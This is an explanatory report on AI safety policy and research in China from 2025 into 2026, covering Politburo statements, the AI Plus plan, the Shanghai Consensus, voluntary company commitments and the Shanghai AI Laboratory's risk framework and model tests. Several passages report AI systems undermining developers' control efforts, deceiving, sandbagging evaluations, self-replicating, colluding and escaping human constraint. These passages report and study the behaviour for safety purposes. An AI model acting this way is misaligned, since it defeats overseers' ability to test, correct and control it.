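# AI safety in China, April to September 2025

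## The Politburo session of April 2025 and the AI Plus plan of August

AI safety policy in China consists of the plans, rules and standards that the authorities use to try to keep AI lawful, reliable and under human control. The Communist Party sets the direction. Its top leaders sit in the Politburo, a body of about two dozen people under General Secretary Xi Jinping. The State Council, China's central government under the premier, turns that direction into plans for ministries and provinces. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, issues most of the rules that companies must follow. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, writes many of the technical standards under the CAC's guidance.

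By early 2025 China had binding rules for recommendation algorithms, for synthetic images, sound and video, and for chatbots and other generative AI services open to the public. The rules mainly covered online content, along with privacy and bias. They hardly addressed loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In December 2024 and January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released models that impressed the industry worldwide and brought AI to the direct attention of the Party's leaders. American export controls were limiting China's access to advanced chips at the time.

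The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (from accident) and "security" (from attack). Translators have to choose one, and an official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean either.

The main events of the period, all in 2025, were these:

- 25 April: the Politburo holds a study session on AI.
- May: the State Council and the national legislature publish their lawmaking plans for the year.
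- Late July: scientists sign the Shanghai Consensus, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the government presents a Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- 26 August: the State Council publishes the AI Plus plan.
- 1 September: rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect.
- 15 September: TC260 releases version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

### The session of 25 April

At a Politburo study session, the leaders hear an expert lecture on one subject, and Xi speaks. Sessions happen about every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting. The public sees only a state media summary, in this case Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which Ben Murphy translated for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

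Preparing a Politburo study session takes months, according to an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Party staff choose the lecturer and revise the text until it fits the leader's priorities, with as many as three rehearsals. The usual purpose is to settle and broadcast a view that Xi already holds. Action sometimes follows. Ministry guidance in 2021 quoted a 2019 session on blockchain, and a July 2023 session on military governance preceded a purge of generals. The contributor notes that three months of preparation for the late April session would have begun in January, during the excitement over DeepSeek.

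The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its former president. He became known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition, and later worked on robotics and industrial automation. He has called AI a double-edged sword and argued that its risks need the attention of philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers. The choice of a lecturer from his field is one of the few clues to what the leaders wanted to hear about, and observers drew different conclusions from it.

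Most of the six paragraphs on Xi's remarks in the summary concern development. He told the Politburo to concentrate on "core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software" and to build a hardware and software system that China itself controls. He wanted AI research tied closely to industry, with companies in the lead, and promised support through tax policy, government purchasing, finance and education. The summary's headline includes the phrase "strongly oriented toward applications" alongside self-reliance.

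The fifth paragraph covers risk in two sentences. Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunity. He asked for faster work on laws, regulations, policies, application norms and ethical criteria. He also asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. He did not describe any specific danger or assign the work to a ministry.

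The Politburo had held one earlier session on AI, on 31 October 2018, with a lecture by Gao Wen of Peking University. Much of the message was the same. In 2018 the leaders also worried about weak basic research and saw China's data and large market as strengths, and the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" was already in use by then. For ChinaTalk's contributor, the new features in 2025 were the prominence of applications, the more specific language on risk, and a whole paragraph on international cooperation.

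### How much had changed

In the days after the session, the Stanford project DigiChina asked a group of specialists what they thought of the summary. The specialists, whose answers are collected in *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, agree on most of the facts but disagree about how important those facts are.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called Xi's reference to "unprecedented" risks his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Singer took the request for monitoring, warning and response systems as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". He also thought the session lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions presented that February as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

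Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, acknowledged that no Chinese leader had called AI risks "unprecedented" before, and that a full paragraph on safety is unusual in a document of this rank. But they traced the parts of the message to older texts. Ethics guidelines from 2021 and the national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, already mention similar mechanisms, and in July 2024 the Party's Central Committee had called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. They concluded that Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy, and doubted that it would speed anything up, since the standards bodies already had detailed work plans.

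Helen Toner of CSET was struck that the summary does not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. She described Zheng as an "old-school machine learning researcher" from outside the areas then booming. She acknowledged that a summary gives only a brief glimpse, and that Chinese regulators were clearly aware of generative AI.

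ChinaTalk's contributor read the choice of lecturers the other way. Gao had co-written a paper in 2021 on the security risks of AGI, and Zheng had spoken about AI's dangers for years, so both of the experts who had briefed the Politburo on AI were among the more worried people in the field. This evidence is thin, because Gao is better known as the head of a laboratory with military links and no outsider has seen the text of Zheng's lecture.

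Three generative AI standards that China's standardisation agency finalised on the day of the session are better evidence of how China defined AI risk in practice. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the main standard lists 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial misconduct. An early technical document also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons, but the drafters removed this before the first public draft and did not restore it. The standards are formally voluntary, but companies have to show that they meet them when they register a service. So on 25 April 2025 the working definition of AI risk in China was still mostly about content, whatever the Politburo discussed in private. A white paper on national security, published on 12 May, again called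 for AI safety oversight and faster legislation without naming specific types of AI risk.

The specialists also differed over what the leaders wanted from AI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the government expects to win its competition with the United States by applying AI rather than by racing to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the passage on chips as a direct response to American technology controls. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought Chinese policymakers tacitly favoured AGI as long as it had economic value and basic safety mechanisms. The summary is consistent with all three readings, but its emphasis on applications favours Loke's, as does the plan the State Council published in August.

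### The phrase "international public good"

Xi closed by saying that AI can be "an international public good that enriches all of humanity". In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Scientists worried about AI had already used nearly the same words. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has lectured at three study sessions, was lead author of a report that described AI *safety* as a global public good. The phrase appeared again in the Venice statement of 2024, which Xue and other Chinese and foreign scientists signed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks. Singer believed that Xi had borrowed directly from such statements, and took this as a sign that ideas from the international safety debate can enter Chinese policy.

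ChinaTalk's contributor thought some influence plausible but pointed to two differences. First, the scientists meant that every country benefits when one country prevents an AI disaster, whereas Xi was talking about AI itself, in a paragraph about building up developing countries' abilities and closing the "global intelligence gap". Second, Xi said *guoji* (国际), "international", where the scientists' phrase has "global", a distinction that Xinhua's own English report blurred. A global good belongs to the whole world, while an international one passes between states, which may offer some partners better terms than others. On this reading, Xi was inviting developing countries to build on Chinese AI.

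The State Council's August plan supports the second reading. The phrase reappears under the heading "Promote inclusive sharing of AI", followed by open-source technology and cooperation on computing power, data and talent. The plan lists joint work on risks as a separate item. The phrase may still have been borrowed, but if so, its meaning changed.

### The AI Plus plan

The AI Plus plan is a set of "opinions", a type of directive that the State Council addresses to provincial governments and its own ministries. It therefore places duties mainly on officials, and affects companies through subsidies, public contracts and later rules. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) is dated 21 August and came out five days later. Its model was "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme in which, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, AI was only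 the eleventh sub-item.

Six fields of application make up the core of the plan:

- **Science and technology:** faster discovery with large scientific models, and new research methods in philosophy and the social sciences too.
- **Industry:** AI in design, production, farming and services, and new companies built around AI from the start.
- **Consumption:** assistants, companionship apps, connected cars, AI phones, robots and wearables.
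- **People's livelihoods:** AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, in teaching and in health care, with retraining for workers.
- **Governance:** city management, public services, disaster prevention, policing and environmental monitoring.
- **Global cooperation:** help for developing countries, and a leading role for the United Nations in AI governance.

The plan then lists eight kinds of support: better models, data, computing power, a good environment for applications, open-source communities, talent, policy and law, and *anquan*. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates the plan, and provinces and ministries may adapt its measures to local conditions.

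The State Council set a target for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also set a goal, without a figure, for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035.

It is unclear what the percentages measure. Geopolitechs took the first to mean that over 70% of people in China would use such products, and compared it with the spread of mobile payment. But the State Council did not specify people, and the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, found no guidance on how to measure penetration. The share could refer to people, households, firms or devices sold. Translations also differ on which products count. Geopolitechs has "terminals, agents and other applications", while CSET has only devices and agents. The plan's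 list of smart devices includes AI phones, computers and connected cars, so if owning one is enough, ordinary replacement of old phones could bring the country most of the way to 70%. If the figure means regular use of agents at work, the target is far more demanding and raises more safety questions, because agents act without a person approving each step.

The last of the plan's eight supports is safety. Officials are to build up *anquan* capabilities for algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications, and to guard against opaque "black-box" models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. They should also "establish and improve" the "AI technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response systems", wording taken almost unchanged from April. Within four months, Xi's request had gone from a summary of a speech to a directive to every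 ministry and province, but it had not become much more specific. The plan sets percentage targets and deadlines for adoption but none for the warning systems. The dangers it lists are those of everyday products, and it does not mention loss of control or help with weapons.

The push for adoption continued in November 2026, when planning agency officials said they would deepen AI Plus during the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

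### The promised laws

Xi had asked for faster lawmaking, but the State Council's legislative plan for 2025, published within weeks of the study session, left out the draft AI Law. The plans for 2023 and 2024 had listed the draft for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The 2025 plan instead included a promise to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI", and the State Council used much the same words in AI Plus.

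Zhang Linghan, a law professor and lead author of a model AI law drafted by scholars, argued that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. According to AI Safety in China's summary of her essays, lawmakers would first add AI provisions to laws already under revision, such as the road traffic law, and issue small, targeted regulations. A comprehensive law could come later. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences described the same sequence a year later in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), a Legal Daily interview on AI legislation. He said that a single law for everything risks ending up as empty principles because AI's uses differ so much between industries. He counted a new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law among the steps already taken.

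The official wording grew more urgent in 2026. On 11 May the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The legislature was more cautious that day and kept AI among its reserve projects, which it reviews only when circumstances allow. At the end of July Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the planning agency, explicitly mentioned an AI Law and speeding it up, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

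On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the agency's department for innovation and high technology, announced faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of a system. Developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) by Phoenix AI Research Institute, the research arm of the news portal ifeng. Their burden would be eased by transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and looser rules. Wang also mentioned the many AI safety incidents around the world that year and said that no company or country could solve the problem alone, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no single national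 law on AI.

On legislation, Wagner and Zhou judged the April session more accurately than Singer did. The monitoring and response systems are harder to check from outside, but China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He may have wanted more than already existed, but it does not sound as if the work was done.

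The description of the danger has changed far more than the law. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked the World AI Conference in July 2026 how people are to get along with "thinking machines". Four months later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, printed an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan also warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI's abilities, systems could develop goals that differ from what people intend, and that this could threaten human survival.

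This warning differs sharply from the summary in which Toner had found no mention of agents or AGI. But it is one sentence in a long essay, much of which deals with the gap between rich and poor countries and with foreign export controls, and a journal essay is not binding. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter web version published on 27 November, kept the sentence in full. As a remedy, Qing Yuan proposed the measures listed in April 2025: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The essay presented these as a system that countries still had to build.

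## The Shanghai Consensus and the safety work shown at the World AI Conference

A month before the AI Plus plan appeared, scientists met in Shanghai and mainly discussed loss of control, which the plan leaves out. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the series that produced the Venice statement. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, started the series near Oxford in October 2023. Meetings in Beijing and Venice followed in 2024. Each meeting ends with a signed statement that does not bind any government or company.

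The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories to the resulting statement, the Shanghai Consensus. They include Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Xue Lan signed again, as did Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic. Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, signed for the first time. Two signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy, evaluates AI systems and helps set standards. Senior staff of ByteDance and Zhipu AI, two major Chinese developers, had signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, but nobody from either company is on the Shanghai list.

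### What the signatories asked for

The signatories claimed that some current AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Propensity is the stronger claim, because a system that can deceive its developers may never do so. The statement supports both claims with several examples and case studies. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the signatories inferred from such evidence that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control, or that criminals might use them.

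That inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence. If a model deceives its developers in a test, its safety training failed there, but the model might still be unable to evade its operators for long in real use. In the same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the meeting's hosts, published test results that fit this narrower claim. A few models reached the warning level for deception, and none went beyond it.

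The first of the three demands was safety assurance. Developers of advanced models would have to evaluate them rigorously, red-team them (have testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), and monitor them before and after release. In the Venice proposals of 2024, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists had already asked developers to show their national authorities that a system would not cross red lines.

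The signatories also wanted global red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. In Beijing, the scientists had proposed a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai red lines instead specify actions that an AI system must never take, so they allow a model that could do something dangerous but reliably does not. This also makes verification harder, because a deceptive model may behave well only during tests.

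Finally, they called for research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety after training. A few days later, Shanghai AI Laboratory presented one early attempt, a project that uses formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) to check code written by AI agents.

IDAIS's account of these demands specifies no forbidden actions, deadline or penalty for crossing a line. In Venice, the scientists had at least suggested an incentive, making market access depend on compliance with global standards. Much of the rest also repeats earlier statements, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference pointed out. Unlike those statements, which placed the risks largely in the future, this one placed some of them in the present.

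The London meeting of 17 to 19 April 2026 produced far more detailed proposals, but mostly about a different danger, the use of AI by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the meeting's statement in full. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay in release. They thought delays particularly important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall these models after release.

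For biology, the London signatories recommended filtering the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models and requiring screening of DNA and other nucleic acid synthesis. They also recommended giving authorities early access to high-risk systems for testing. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one of the later risks the world should prepare for.

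### Zheng Nanning and the safety plenary

The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai the day after the July 2025 meeting ended. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured to the Politburo in April, gave one of the keynotes. He spoke about "intent-driven" AI, meaning systems that understand goals, make plans and work with other AI agents. According to Concordia AI, whose staff attended the conference, one slide dealt with safety and governance. Zheng argued that AI already shows some capacity for self-improvement. He said a system in charge of its own training would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies or countries that rush deployment for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight.

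Zheng's speech makes it more plausible that the subject came up in April, but it is only weak evidence of what the Politburo heard. He spoke three months later, to a different audience, and gave the subject one slide. He had not spoken publicly about the risks of frontier AI before, so he may have formed these views after April. The earlier warnings that ChinaTalk's contributor pointed to were more general. Party staff also vet Politburo lectures, so a worried lecturer could not say whatever he liked.

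The conference also had its first plenary session devoted explicitly to safety. The organiser was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that Singer had expected to gain credibility from the April session. Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the state planning agency, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a danger that had been removed from the text of China's main generative AI standard.

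CnAISDA has no evident power to inspect a company or stop a release, and its best-documented activity is bringing people together. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a discussion that CnAISDA organised at the 2026 conference.

### The company commitments

The most concrete product of the 2025 plenary was a revised set of voluntary company commitments, which CAICT promotes with an industry alliance. Seventeen companies had signed the original version in December 2024. The revision kept the five commitments on safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency about models.

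The sixth commitment was originally to advance research on frontier AI safety. In the new version, companies also promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to better assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. The new version does not define those frontier risks, and it drops the original's references to agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines). A new seventh commitment is to take part in international dialogue on safety and to share good practice.

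The phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin joined in July, bringing the number of signatories to 22. None of the five is a leading developer of large language models. DeepSeek, a leading developer, was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The reason is unclear. Concordia AI describes the five as joining the original 17 signatories and mentions no departures.

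The companies disclose little about what they do to keep these promises. A website launched with the new version summarises 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found the summaries generic and learned little about any one company. A signatory can therefore claim to test its models without revealing which dangers it tests for or what result would delay a release. AI Frontiers reported that compliance with an earlier international pledge, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, was also patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled it.

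Disclosure was still limited a year later. When the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed nine developers for its 2026 safety report, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that two companies outside China, the American xAI and the French Mistral, did not respond either.

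### Red lines, yellow lines and the tests of 18 models

Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a much more specific document at the conference, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is a guide for developers of general-purpose models and covers six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the process. It builds on the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should advance in proportion to capability, which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented in 2024.

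A red line in the framework is an outcome that nobody should tolerate. A yellow line is an early warning indicator, a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. The framework defines each scenario by a combination of where people use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which ability the harm requires. For example, skill at finding errors in laboratory protocols is useful to biologists, but it could also remove an obstacle for someone trying to make a biological weapon.

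The two lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may deploy a green model routinely, with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen far enough.

The companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), applied this scheme to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen were open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers first measured general ability on 12 benchmarks, then ran separate tests in seven risk areas.

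| Risk area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding hidden data on protected servers; turning a vulnerability into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developers' goals while pursuing others | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine without human supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
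| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose during evaluation | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusing dangerous requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
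| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but the closed models included small or fast versions, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the tests did not establish what the strongest systems of the time could do. The researchers could not reach a firm verdict on biology and chemistry without studying in more detail how an attack might unfold. They also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually declining in newer models.

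In an update dated February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, but none came from DeepSeek. Reasoning models had become considerably more persuasive. The researchers also found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when just 1% to 5% of its training data was flawed. A new training method made the models less susceptible to persuasion, reducing shifts in opinion by up to 62%. Reminding agents to act safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had picked up from experience.

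The cyber results soon became outdated. Liu and colleagues found that models consistently failed challenges that required long planning. Two months later, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

By November 2026 the framework had reached version 2.0 (unrelated to the government-backed Framework 2.0 of September 2025) and had a companion for open-weight models, written by Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer formerly known as Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of the original safeguards assume developers can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it, none of which is possible once the weights are public. It therefore recommends that developers act on earlier warning signs when they test such a model before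 release. Its list of added risks omits loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

### Risk monitoring in 2026

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 developers, Chinese and foreign. It scores models on capability and safety in four domains and calculates a risk index. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives the first results, for the third quarter of 2025. The highest index of any model had risen over the previous year by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control.

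Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. Only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than a fifth. Only four models scored above 80 points on a test of honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early indicator of loss of control.

Among the Chinese models, the indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed low.

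In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control, the danger that had most worried the scientists in Shanghai, had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise was much larger than in 2025, but changes in measurement may account for part of the increase, since Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July.

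### Concern and obligation

There is a good case that this work reflects serious concern that extends beyond a few academics. Staff of a state think tank signed the Consensus, and an official of the planning agency vouched for CnAISDA. The Shanghai Party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo, received Hinton and Yao before the conference. Building tests for deception and self-replication takes far more work than signing a statement, and Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated that work within seven months. Some companies have since gone further. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.AI's model GLM-5.3.

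Concern about loss of control over AI may even have reached China's top leaders. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech identified it as his first known mention of the risk. The same contributor doubted that China's leaders worry about misaligned systems in the way the international safety community does, since Party theorists also use "human control" to mean preserving human judgment and power in general.

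However, none of this obliged anyone to act. A developer that finds its model in the red zone has to stop only if it has chosen to follow the framework. The official summaries of Hinton's meetings mention no specific risk. Safety also took up little more of the conference than it had in 2024. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15.

The group of people involved is also small. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Consensus. His organisation co-wrote the framework, contributed to the tests of 18 models, runs the monitoring platform and publishes the newsletter through which many foreign readers follow AI safety in China. Several apparently separate signs of concern therefore come from the same source.

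The companies with the most capable models were free to ignore all of this, which matters more for judging how far China had gone by the end of 2025 than whether the people involved were sincere. The scientists themselves came to doubt that promises were enough, and in London they asked for the thresholds for testing and delayed release to be "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

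## The Global AI Governance Action Plan and the world AI cooperation organization

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) on 26 July 2025, the day after the scientists' meeting ended. More than 1,000 senior representatives from over 40 countries and international organisations attended the ceremony, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Li said that hallucinations, deepfakes and AI proliferation had attracted wide attention, and that society urgently needed to agree on how to balance development with security. He argued that people should always control AI, described global AI governance as fragmented, and offered "more Chinese solutions".

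Concordia AI found Li's main messages very similar to those of his speech a year earlier, although the unpublished full text went deeper into some topics.

The conference adopted a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Li announced that China wanted to found a world AI cooperation organization. A year later, the organization had a treaty and a headquarters city, but nobody was yet in charge of most of the plan's safety measures.

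### The 13 points

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) begins with Xi's language from April about an "international public good" and unprecedented risks. Most of the points are about getting AI built and used. Points 1 to 4 cover joint research, AI in factories, farming and health care, and the construction of clean power, networks and data centres. They also include a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which is almost certainly a complaint about American export controls, though the text mentions no country. Point 5 promotes open-source development. Under point 9, governments should lead by using AI in their own public services and regularly assess the safety of those systems.

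Point 6 calls for freer movement of data across borders, perhaps through a global sharing platform, along with privacy protection and action against bias. Point 7 proposes common standards for the energy and water that AI uses. Point 8, on technical standards in general, relies on dialogue between national bodies and on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

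Point 11 makes the United Nations the "main channel" for governance. It supports the scientific panel on AI and the global dialogue between governments that the UN was then setting up. Point 12 calls for the leading AI countries to help poorer ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. The last point encourages companies, think tanks and researchers from different countries to keep talking to each other.

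### The safety provisions

Most of the plan's safety measures are in point 10, which calls for countries to assess risks promptly and build a system for testing and evaluating AI. It also says they should explore "categorized and tiered management", which means sorting AI systems by type and level of risk and supervising the riskier ones more strictly. The plan does not define the tiers, so governments could follow it even if one reserved the top tier for models that help people make weapons and another for chatbots that discuss forbidden politics.

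The plan also calls on countries to share information about safety risks and threats and to develop emergency responses. This is an international version of the monitoring and response system that Xi requested in April. Sharing information would be useful because a weakness in a widely used model affects every country where people use it. But governments would have to tell their rivals about weaknesses, and the plan does not specify what they should report, to whom or how quickly.

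Traceability is meant to prevent misuse. If investigators can trace a harmful output or action back to the service that produced it, they may be able to find the person responsible. Point 10 also calls for more research on making AI interpretable and transparent, better protection of training data, and open platforms for sharing good practice.

Point 5 of the plan also calls for a compliance system for open-source AI and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. The same point aims to make AI cheaper and easier to obtain, and to let "non-sensitive technology resources" flow freely. The plan does not specify which models count as sensitive, which matters because developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

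The other measure, listed in point 12 among the forms of help for developing countries, is platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of tests done in another. A country without its own testing laboratories would save money, and a developer would not have to repeat the tests in every market. This works only if both countries test for the same things. China's main generative AI standard covers political content but not deception or self-replication, while some foreign regulators would want tests for deception and self-replication but not for political content.

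The plan lists "controllability" among its general principles but does not mention loss of control, biological or chemical weapons, or red lines. The Shanghai Consensus, signed by scientists, had called for red lines in the same city a day earlier.

### Whose plan it was

Concordia AI saw strong support for international safety measures in the plan but doubted its practical effect. The plan came out under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and nobody had publicly identified a body to implement it. The document's form probably explains the contrast between its strong support for safety and its doubtful effect. A conference cannot give orders to Chinese ministries or foreign governments, and the text appeals to "all parties", with many sentences beginning "We need to". People abroad still treated the plan as Chinese policy. The American National Standards Institute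 wrote in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) that it reflected China's ambition to shape global AI governance.

The White House had published America's AI Action Plan three days earlier. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, summarises its three parts as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Both plans favour rapid adoption and more infrastructure, but the American plan aims to keep the country's lead, while the Chinese plan invites other countries to work together, with the UN at the centre. China's real counterpart to the American plan is its domestic AI Plus plan, published in August, so comparing only the two July documents makes China's policy look more international than it was.

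### From proposal to treaty

In July 2025 the organization was still being planned. According to Concordia AI, official media announced three aims: deeper cooperation on innovation, inclusive development that narrows the gap between countries, and coordinated governance to keep AI beneficial. The headquarters would "tentatively" be in Shanghai, and there was no timetable. At a ministerial meeting during the conference, attended by over 30 other countries and international organisations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited governments to help with the initial design.

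Xi took up the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit, as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out, and Xi was able to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation on AI. According to Caixin Global, preparations sped up after China and Zambia, at UN headquarters in New York, promoted helping developing countries with AI.

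On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. Xi, giving the keynote in place of the premier, announced its creation the next day at the opening of WAIC. The conference had grown as a diplomatic event, with official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

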